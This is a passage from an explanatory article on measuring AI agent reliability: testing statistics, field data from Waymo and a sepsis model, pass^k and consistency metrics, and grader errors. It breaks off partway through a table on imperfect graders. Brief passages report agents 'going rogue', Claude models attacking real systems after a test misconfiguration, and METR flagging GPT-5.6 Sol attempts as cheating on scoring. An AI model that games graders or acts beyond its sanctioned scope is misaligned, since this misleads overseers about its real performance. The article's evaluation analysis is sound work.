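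Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose about 3.6-fold, while total testing time rose almost 12-fold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct way to rule that out is to run the repaired program for a long time.

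Their paper also asks what an observer should believe after a perfect record. For someone who starts with no knowledge of the system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for a further t hours is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an observer without strong earlier evidence watches a system run for 1,000 hours without failure, the odds are even that it will survive another 1,000. Even odds on a billion hours would require a billion hours of observation without failure. An observer with strong earlier evidence can start from a more favourable belief, but then most of the final confidence comes from that belief. For example, a 1,000-hour test supports an expected life of a million hours only for someone who already expected nearly that long.

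This shifts the dispute to the quality of the earlier evidence. A company might argue that because its last ten products all met their targets, the next one probably will too. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for an observer with no other knowledge, n successes in n attempts give the next attempt a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success. Ten successes give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product misses its target by an unknown amount. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they knew of no accepted measure of similarity between programs. Mathematical proof can establish more, but it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that several kinds of evidence together justify more confidence than any one alone, but they expected the gain to be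 modest for the strictest requirements.

Another common answer is to have a second system check the first. If the agent makes a mistake on 1 request in 1,000 and the checking model misses 1 mistake in 1,000, the company can multiply the two rates and claim one in a million only when the models fail independently. Even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Language models may be worse. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

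Defenders of numerical claims reply that the requirement is often far less extreme. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. By Butler and Finelli's own figures, a system that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need about 1.3 years of testing to meet the same one-in-a-billion requirement. The shop's agent is closer to this case than to a flight computer, since the company can run many copies at once against simulated customers. If the shop would accept 1 wrong refund in 1,000, 3,000 trials without an error are enough, and the company could probably run them in a day.

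In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubts are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results is correct, and more trials don't reduce either. For the company, the doubts are whether the simulated customers are realistic and whether the grader is correct.

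They also put more weight than before on confidence in the argument itself. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) took up the same problem for claims that rest on expert judgement. If an expert is 99% sure that an agent fails on fewer than 1 request in 100,000, there is a 1% chance that the expert is wrong. If nothing is known about how often the agent would fail in that case, it might fail on every request. The shop then can't rule out a failure probability of about 1% on the next request, which is a thousand times the claimed limit.

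Safety engineers therefore write a safety case, a structured argument that combines tests with evidence about the system's design and use. The strongest parts of the argument often concern something simpler than the whole software. For example, if a short program outside the language model rejects every refund above $100, the shop needs to check that program and confirm that the agent has no other way to issue money. It doesn't need to estimate how often the agent would pay out $40,000. It can then use sampling for ordinary mistakes, which are frequent enough to measure. International standards similarly don't rely on testing alone. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

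### The mix of demands in real use

All the formulas so far describe the population that the test tasks came from. Reliability engineers call the mix of inputs that a system receives in practice its operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a failure rate measured in testing predicts the rate in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of that profile.

A shop that receives the same types of request as the test, but in different proportions, can reweight the results, as in the earlier refund example. If wⱼ is the share of requests of type j in the shop's own traffic and p̂ⱼ is the failure rate on that type in the test, the estimated failure rate in use is

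p(use) = Σ wⱼ × p̂ⱼ

Suppose the company's 20 failures break down as follows, and two shops are considering the agent:

| Type of request | Test tasks | Failures | Failure rate | Share at shop A | Share at shop B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | 120 | 3 | 2.5% | 80% | 50% |
| Address change | 50 | 5 | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Refund | 30 | 12 | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| **Estimated failure rate** | | | **10%** | **5.5%** | **18.3%** |
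| **95% interval (bell-curve)** | | | **5.8% to 14.2%** | **2.8% to 8.2%** | **11.1% to 25.4%** |

Shop B should expect more than three times as many failures as shop A from the same agent. Shop B's estimate is also less certain than the company's, even though both use the same 200 runs, because it depends heavily on the 30 refund tasks. Shop B would learn more from another 100 refund tasks than from another 1,000 order lookups.

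Reweighting can't supply results for kinds of requests that the test left out. If shop B also handles refunds in foreign currencies and the company tested none, the agent's failure rate on those is unknown. The profile can also change once the agent is in use. Customers may bring it harder problems as they come to trust it, and a fraudster who finds a request that triggers a wrong refund will send it again. A random sample of last September's requests would contain very few such requests.

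### Counting failures after deployment

Records from real use avoid much of this guesswork, since the requests are the ones the system faces. They have sometimes contradicted a vendor's figures. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, supplied many American hospitals with a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, meaning that the model would score a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it about 80% of the time. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the curve of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18%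 of all patients. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

The researchers could count the missed cases because they had records for every patient, including those for whom the model raised no alert. Someone who looked only at the alerts would have seen the false alarms but not the missed cases.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes one of the fullest sets of field data on any AI system. The figures that Waymo gives through June 2026 cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They compare its crash rates with those of human drivers on the same kinds of roads. The crash counts below follow from its published rates and reductions:

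| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Readers need the mileage to interpret the crash counts. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but that the number per mile fell. Mileage also lets a reader calculate the uncertainty. Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% interval of about 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles, and even the upper end is less than a sixth of the human rate.

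The bound for zero failures also applies to miles driven, and it shows that two records without failures can support different conclusions. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta, and its tables show a 100% reduction for both. In Los Angeles it drove 67.1 million miles, so the upper bound is 3/67.1, or 0.04 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it drove 8.6 million miles, so the upper bound is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta record therefore doesn't rule out a higher rate of serious-injury crashes than human drivers have.

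Waymo also lets outsiders check its work. Anyone can download its mileage for each location and a list of its crashes, with the identifiers of the reports it must file with the federal road safety agency. It adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which is the same kind of reweighting as in the shop example, and publishes the data needed to repeat the adjustment. Some of its choices are debatable. It raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, but this national estimate may not hold in its cities. It makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably works against Waymo.

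An outside study gives some support to Waymo's claim of fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that independent researchers counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The 68% reduction is smaller than the 82% Waymo reports for injury crashes, but the two figures cover different amounts of driving and may not count the same crashes.

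The right denominator for a failure rate depends on the question. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars have no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California. A city that wants to know how driverless cars affect street safety should count those miles, because an empty car can still hit a cyclist. A passenger who wants to know the risk of a journey would need the number of crashes with a passenger on board divided by the number of passenger journeys.

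Field failures also tend to cluster, as related test items do. Pan and colleagues examined 479 disengagements, in which a test car left autonomous mode, from four companies in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Under a standard model that treats the events as independent, Waymo's estimated rate fell by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 points. But the counts varied about twice as much as that model allows. Correcting for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, and the estimated improvement was no longer distinguishable from no change.

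### Incident lists without a denominator

AI developers have also begun to publish accounts of what their agents do wrong. The September article *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered OpenAI's first reports under a new disclosure framework, which described six incidents. OpenAI disclosed four more in October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). That month, Anthropic published an account of unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites.

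Lists like these give the number of failures but not the number of tasks in which a failure could have happened. Ten incidents would be alarming if they came from a thousand tasks but might be an excellent result if they came from a billion. A longer list next year could mean that agents had become less reliable, that people were using them more, or that the company had searched harder for failures. For this reason, Pan and colleagues use incident reports only to classify causes, not to calculate rates. They want public registries to also record how much agents are used, in units such as hours of work or tool calls.

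The denominator of a failure rate should count only trials in which the failure could have occurred. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on Claude models that had reached the open internet during tests and attacked real systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes four cases, all from tests that one outside partner had built. Dividing four by the 481 million transcripts searched would give a tiny rate, but in most of those transcripts the model presumably had no opportunity to fail in this way. In the four cases, the models had been instructed to carry out cyberattacks in what they were told was a simulation, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A useful rate would divide the attacks by the number of runs under those conditions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything.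 That claim is about the operational profile, so the relevant evidence is the transcripts of ordinary use.

### What field data can miss

A failure enters the records only if someone notices it. OpenAI rated two of the incidents it added in October "critical", yet Forlini reports that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. Crashes are hard to overlook, and Waymo's cars record them with their own sensors. Failures by the shop's agent can be much harder to notice. A customer may complain about a refund that is $50 too small but probably won't complain about one that is $50 too large, so a failure rate based on complaints would miss most of the overpayments.

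Field data also cover only past use. Most of Waymo's results combine every software version it has used since it began driving without a human, because smaller groups would contain too few crashes to analyse. The results are therefore weak evidence that its latest release is reliable. The published comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and its cities get little snow. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. It relies on a safety case for each new release and later uses the crash data to check whether its approval process works.

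People can hide a system's failures too. If staff correct the agent's mistakes before customers see them, the shop's records measure the agent and the staff together, and the failure rate may jump when the shop reassigns the staff. The shop can find both these corrections and unreported errors by checking a random sample of finished requests, including those that drew no complaint. If it compares the agent's original decisions with its refund policy in 300 such cases and finds no mistakes, it can put an upper bound of 1% on the rate of unreported errors.

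## Repeated runs, changed conditions and stated confidence

A failure rate, whether from a test or from real use, doesn't show whether the agent would fail on the same requests again. Suppose two agents each pass 180 of the company's 200 tasks in a single run. One always fails the same 20 tasks and passes the rest, while the other has a 10% chance of failing any task on any attempt. The item records from that run can't distinguish the two agents, because a single pass or fail doesn't show how often an agent would succeed at that task.

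A second run would tell the two agents apart. The steady agent would fail the same 20 tasks again, while the erratic agent would fail about 20 tasks, only about two of which it had failed the first time.

### Success every time and success at least once

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced a measure for this called pass^k. It is the probability that a system succeeds at a task in all of k independent runs, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds. If pᵢ is the success rate on task i, then

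pass^k = average of pᵢᵏ

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

With one run, both equal the ordinary success rate. With more runs, they move apart for the erratic agent and stay put for the steady one:

| Agent | One run | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic: every task succeeds 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.99999 |
| Steady: nine tasks in ten always succeed, the rest always fail | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

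Programmers use pass@k for generated code, where automatic tests can pick out the one attempt that works. It is of little use for judging a system that issues refunds, because the shop can't issue five refunds and then choose the correct one.

Testers don't know pᵢ, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k for a task as C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This is the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. For an agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 20/56, or 0.36. Cubing 6/8 would give 0.42, but that method overestimates pass^3 on average. The corresponding estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), which is 1 here because, with only two failures, every group of three runs includes a success.

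It is easy to misread pass^k as the chance of getting through k customers. If ten customers bring ten different requests drawn at random, both agents have the same 35% chance of serving them all correctly. A shop whose customers each ask once will see about as many failures from one agent as from the other. The difference matters when the same job comes back, such as a nightly stock check, or when the shop wants to know whether a successful trial will hold up. It also shows how concentrated the failures are:

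pass^2 − (success rate)² = variance of pᵢ across tasks

This is 0 for the erratic agent and 0.09 for the steady one.

### How steady recent agents are

In 2024 Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o passed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in one run, but under 25% in all of eight. Models released since then succeed more often, and many still lose a large part of their score on repetition. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gave several of them eight runs at each of its tasks:

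| Model | One run | All eight runs | At least one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.76 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have the same average. Astra can solve more of the tasks if it gets enough attempts, but Sol has more tasks that it solves every time. Neither is close to the erratic agent, which has a 44% chance of success on each attempt and would almost never succeed eight times in a row. The ranking of models can also change when success is required in all eight runs. GLM-5.2 scored only 0.29 for success in one run but 0.16 for success in all eight, which puts it ahead of Astra on that measure.

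In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used tasks much closer to the shop's. They tested 507 refunds, booking changes, insurance claims and internal support requests, with 20 runs of each. A run counts as a success only if the database ends in the required state with no unwanted changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and passed 47.5% of tasks in all 20 runs. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, succeeded in 51.7% of runs. It passed 89.4% of tasks at least once but only 10.9% all 20 times, so its results varied between runs on more than three-quarters of the tasks.

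The standard errors in their results show a similar contrast between two models with nearly equal averages, GPT-6 Astra (58.3% of runs succeeded) and Kimi-K3 (57.4%). If a model with such an average passed each task either always or never, its standard error across the 507 tasks would be about 2.2 points. Astra's was 2.03, so it mostly failed the same tasks each time. Kimi-K3's was 1.55, so its results varied more between runs, and it passed only 17.6% of tasks in all 20 runs. Astra was therefore steady on business requests but much less so on financial audits, so a buyer can't assume that a consistency figure for one kind of work applies to another.

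Single-run results also tend to shift in a predictable direction when tasks are repeated. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks five times and compared the results with the scores already on record. Depending on the model, results varied on 18% to 46% of tasks. Recorded passes tended to do worse on repetition and recorded failures tended to do better, because some of the passes had been lucky and some of the failures unlucky. The two effects cancelled, and no model's average rose by more than 0.03. A company that reruns only the failed tasks will therefore see an improvement even if its agent has not changed.

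When a benchmark gives partial credit, the tester must also decide what counts as success before calculating pass^k. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models five runs at each of 100 programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 earned the highest average credit, 67.3%. But on 80 of the tasks no model earned full credit in all five runs, so Opus 5.5 earned full credit every time on at most 20.

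Some failures are so consistent that more runs add little, and someone has to find out why they happen. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, 11 of 13 agents never got one class of tasks right in all three attempts, and the failures recurred from one attempt to the next.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that pass^k is an average over tasks, so it doesn't show which tasks became more or less dependable after a change. The study uses paired tests on repeated runs to find those tasks. An auditor should ask for the number of successes on each task, which is enough to calculate pass^k for every k up to the number of runs.

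### Consistency, and an error in measuring it

Repetition under identical conditions is only one way to probe an agent. Rabanser and colleagues, whose four dimensions of reliability are consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, define twelve measures across them. Each runs from 0 to 1, with higher values better. For consistent outcomes, the current measure is

outcome consistency = average of (2p̂ − 1)²

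where p̂ is the observed success rate on a task. A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, a task that passes half the time scores 0, and one that passes four times in five scores 0.36.

The preprint used a different, incorrect formula, which was one minus the ratio of the sample variance to p̂(1 − p̂). For pass-or-fail results, this ratio equals K/(K − 1) for every task with mixed results, where K is the number of runs. With five runs the ratio is 1.25, so each of these tasks scored −0.25, which the calculation then clipped to 0. A task with four passes in five therefore counted as no more consistent than one with three. Four outside readers noticed the mistake independently, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results page. The tracker attributes the error to the choice of variance estimator, but the usual alternative would have made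 the ratio exactly 1 and the score still 0. The corrected formula works because it divides by 1/4, the largest variance a pass-or-fail result can have.

The new formula has two properties that a reader of the scores should know about. It depends on accuracy: an agent that improved from 10% to 50% on every task would drop from 0.64 to 0. In the tracker's table, the least accurate of the 15 agents, at 16.7%, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80, presumably because it fails so dependably. The score also depends on the number of runs. Its expected value is

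(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

for a task with true success rate p, so an agent that tosses a coin on every task would average 0.20 with five runs.

An outcome consistency score is informative when reported with the accuracy and the number of runs. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.83. If GPT-5.5 had a 79.5% chance of succeeding at each task, five runs would give a consistency of about 0.48. The reported score is much higher, so most of its failures must fall on the same tasks.

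The other three consistency measures compare how the agent worked in different runs. One compares the mix of actions, and another compares their order. The third measures how much cost, time or the number of calls varies, relative to its average.

### Robustness to changed conditions

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by changing something that shouldn't affect the answer and testing again:

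robustness = accuracy under the change / accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1

An agent's robustness can be scored by dividing its success rate under changed conditions by its original success rate. This can be done for rephrased instructions, for faults such as a tool that times out, and for changes of format, such as a database that returns "2:00 PM" where it used to return "14:00:00". An agent whose success rate falls from 90% to 81% when customers phrase their requests differently scores 0.90.

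Because the ratio compares two averages, it misses churn, so an auditor also needs repeated results for each task under both conditions.

### Confidence that predicts failure

An agent that can detect when it has probably failed can request help. To measure this ability, the tester asks the agent for its confidence in each result, cᵢ, and compares it with the outcome, yᵢ, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

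Calibration concerns whether the stated percentages are right on average. The tester sorts the results into bins by confidence and, for each bin b, takes the gap between the average confidence and the success rate:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) × |success rate in b − average confidence in b|

where n_b is the number of results in the bin and N is the total. The sum is the calibration error. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, the same area under the curve that the Michigan researchers used for the sepsis model. The Brier score combines the two qualities as an average squared error, which Rabanser and colleagues turn round so that higher is better:

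Brier measure = 1 − (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Consider two agents that both succeed on 90% of requests:

| What the agent states | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% after every request | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 95% after a success, 45% after a failure | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The perfectly calibrated agent doesn't help the shop find mistakes, because its confidence is the same for good and bad refunds. With the other agent, staff could catch all the mistakes by reviewing every request where its confidence is below 70%.

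The Brier measure also rises with accuracy alone. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 on the airline tasks, and an agent with the same accuracy that stated 79.5% confidence every time would have scored 0.837. The tracker uses the Brier measure as its overall predictability score, but discrimination, which was 0.72 for GPT-5.5, is more useful to a buyer who wants to know whether an agent can flag its own failures.

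Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent for its confidence only after it has finished the task. A shop that wanted to act on that confidence would have to hold each refund until the agent had reported it.

### The severity of failures

For safety, Rabanser and colleagues record whether the agent broke any of a set of rules, such as verifying the customer's identity, and how serious each violation was. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation. For each task with a violation, the worst one gets a weight: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Then

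harm score = 1 − average weight among tasks with a violation

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

GPT-5.5 had a compliance of 0.936 and a harm score of 0.40 on the airline tasks. Combining these gives 1 − 0.064 × 0.60, or 0.96, which may sound reassuring even though the agent broke a rule in about one task in sixteen.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because averaging could mask rare but severe failures. The safety score has the same problem, because its heaviest weight is only four times its lightest. A $40,000 refund that nobody requested would count as much as four minor lapses. The shop would do better to record the dollar amount of each mistaken refund.

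Each measure needs its own records:

| Measure | What the tester has to record |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency, pass^k | The result of every run of every task |
| Consistency of actions | The ordered actions in every run |
| Consistency of resources | Cost, time and number of calls for every run |
| Robustness | Results under normal and changed conditions, with the exact change |
| Predictability | Stated confidence beside each result, and the question that elicited it |
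| Safety | The transcript, the rules, and each violation with its severity |

### What the experiment found

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks: GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and the airline part of τ-bench, which they cut from 50 tasks to 26 because the rest contained errors. Every agent attempted each task five times. They used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each instruction, with typos and fragments like those of real users. They also injected faults into tool calls, changed data formats, and asked each agent afterwards to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Finally, they used GPT-4o to judge the violations and their severity.

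Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, where, according to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The most accurate agent in the tracker's table, at 80.0%, ranks third for reliability.

Consistency improved least. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

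Calibration improved, most clearly in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks, but on GAIA it stagnated, and in some of the newest models it got worse. These models had become better at estimating how often they fail, but not at recognizing which tasks they had failed. Safety also improved. Recent models broke far fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is the kind that matters most to the shop.

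Most agents scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and format changes, but their robustness to rephrased instructions varied widely. The fault scores may be high partly because the test exposed agents to few faults. The software injected a fault into 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode it then retried the call itself up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent would see a fault only if all three retries failed, which would happen in about 2% of calls (0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.30).

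The paraphrases could also make an agent look more fragile than it is. The software discarded very short paraphrases, but a longer one could still omit a detail from the original and cause the agent to fail.

### Whether reliability is separate from capability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately because two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did on the financial audits. They agree that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be reliable, since it would always succeed and could always be certain, but they say current agents are far from perfect.

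The objection is stronger at higher accuracy. With an average success rate of 90%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.90. At 99%, it must lie between 0.95 and 0.99, so repeated runs can add much less information. Higher accuracy doesn't limit severity in the same way, because the one failure in a hundred could still be the $40,000 refund.

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be nearly useless, and an agent that can reach a goal in several ways may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can weight the dimensions to suit their purpose or leave some out. The shop needs the same refund decision each time, but it doesn't matter whether the agent looks up the order or the customer's address first.

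A buyer can reasonably choose its own weights, but a seller that chooses them after seeing the results can usually find a combination that makes its agent look good. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts many of the same measures but keeps them separate, and it recommends setting a minimum for each before the runs begin.

The experiment used only two benchmarks, and their results conflict on whether reliability has improved much, so a third could change the conclusion. On the airline benchmark, a single task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. The team used one scaffold for each benchmark, and the same models might behave differently with other tools and prompts. Where possible, they also set the sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words, so agents that run at higher temperatures may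 be less consistent than the results suggest. The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgements, which can be wrong or inconsistent.

These limits matter less for the shop than for a claim about the whole industry. The shop can ask the company to run the agent five times on each of the shop's own 200 tasks, repeat those runs with rephrased requests, and record the agent's confidence before each refund goes out. That would take about 2,000 runs. The shop and the company could agree in advance that the agent must pass, say, 85% of refund tasks in all five runs and never pay the wrong customer.

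## The grader's judgements as part of the evidence

A condition such as "never pay the wrong customer" is only useful if the grader can detect a payment to the wrong customer. If the company's grader compares only the refunded amount with the expected amount, it will pass a refund that went to the wrong person in all five runs. Every score therefore depends on both the system and the grader. When a score is wrong, either may be at fault, and a reader needs the grader's individual judgements to find out which.

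Different graders tend to make different mistakes:

| Grader | How it decides | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Matching rule | Compares the answer with a stored one | Rejects a right answer in an unexpected form |
| Program, such as a unit test | Runs the output or inspects its effects | Passes work with faults that no test covers |
| Human rater | Reads the output and applies a rubric | Applies the rubric differently from other raters |
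| Judge model | Reads the output and follows a prompt | Misreads the output, or prefers some outputs for irrelevant reasons |

### Matching rules and reference answers

A matching rule usually has to find the answer within a longer output before it can compare it. Singh saw how much this step can matter when testing the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K's mathematics problems. The stricter of the testing software's two extraction rules expects a number directly after four hash signs, and it rejected answers in which the model had put a dollar sign before the number. It voided 617 of 1,000 answers, although another extraction program found that 336 of those were right. Changing the extraction rule raised the model's measured accuracy from 0.232 to 0.566 on the same outputs.

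In another comparison on 200 problems, 91 answers failed under the strict rule but passed under the flexible one, and none did the opposite. Switching rules therefore changed 45.5% of the results, while compressing the model changed 28.7% on average. This was one small model on one benchmark, but a company that scored its old release with the strict rule and its new one with the flexible rule could report a large improvement even if the model had not changed.

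The reference answer can also be too narrow. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Its designers ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval around their results. When all three runs gave the same number, the interval had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a computer's rounding. Some tasks were also ambiguous, and the grader accepted only one of the valid readings. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the designers regraded eight of Claude Opus 4.5's answers by hand as correct and removed one task whose data was no longer online. These changes raised the agent's accuracy from 78% to 95%. An earlier rise from 42% to 78% came from a different scaffold.

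The percentages are consistent with 35 successes in 45 tasks before the correction and 42 in 44 after it. Eight new successes should have brought the total to 43, unless the agent had already received credit for the removed task or for one of the eight. A list of the old and new verdicts would explain the difference.

These faults mattered less when the best agents scored around 20%. A grader that rejects a sixth of all correct answers takes about 3 points from an agent that is right 20% of the time, but about 16 points from one that is right 95% of the time. Grading errors also distort comparisons when only some systems' scores are corrected. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard shows a manually checked score for only the top entry. The second entry's 62% comes from the automatic grader, so readers can't compare it with the top entry's corrected 95.5%.

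Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations that physicists had already solved. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as errors. Checking these with the physicists revealed subtle mistakes in the physicists' own solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. The team also found that two problems left a convention open, and widened the answer key to accept the agents' choices.

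The corrections in both cases favoured the system, partly because people look for grading errors where the system and the key disagree. If both contain the same mistake, nobody has a reason to look. A shared mistake is unlikely for a physics calculation whose answer is hard to guess, but much more likely for a refund policy that the company misread when writing both the agent's instructions and the answer key. A company that rechecks only its agent's failures can only raise the agent's score, so it should also recheck a random sample of the passes.

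### Programs that check too little

Unit tests run a piece of code and compare what it does with what it should do. They avoid most problems of wording, but they can't detect a fault that nobody wrote a test for. For example, maintainers would have rejected some SWE-bench repairs that passed the tests. Kirgis and colleagues report that many of the maintainers' objections concerned readability, code quality and the project's standards.

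Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a coding benchmark designed to close this gap. Maintainers wrote the tasks and defined what they would accept, and the graders combine unit tests with rubrics. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, an established benchmark. The reduction means little without the starting rate. It would leave almost one in ten bad solutions passing if half passed before, but only about one in fifty if a tenth did.

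Agents can also exploit a weak test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, estimates how long a task an agent can complete half the time, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts it classified as cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and the higher figure is far above that limit. The document also explains that language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and that several people check each flagged run before METR changes its score.

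Scoring code can contain ordinary bugs too. Kirgis and colleagues cite one in HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, that understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision of the whole test, updated 53 tasks and removed 15, in some cases because the scoring function had errors. It also added 73 tasks and moved to different testing software, so the new estimates don't show how much the scoring errors alone had mattered.

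Bugs that turn a missing result into a good one are especially misleading. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) used three automatic scanners to look for security problems in cloud configuration files written by language models. At one stage, a file format mismatch made one scanner's findings read as zero for ten of the twelve model configurations. The analysis also treated files the models never produced as free of vulnerabilities. Neither fault caused an error message. Another fault, in the count of resources per file, turned a 14% decrease into an apparent increase of 2,528%. Shaw recommends checking derived counts against the original files, because several of the wrong results looked plausible.

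### The arithmetic of an imperfect grader

Even a fairly accurate grader can misreport a low failure rate. Suppose the shop's agent fails on 1% of requests, and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 2% of successes. Over 10,000 requests, the result would be:

| | Grader flags a failure | Grader passes the request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True failures** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **True successes** | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
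| **Total** | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

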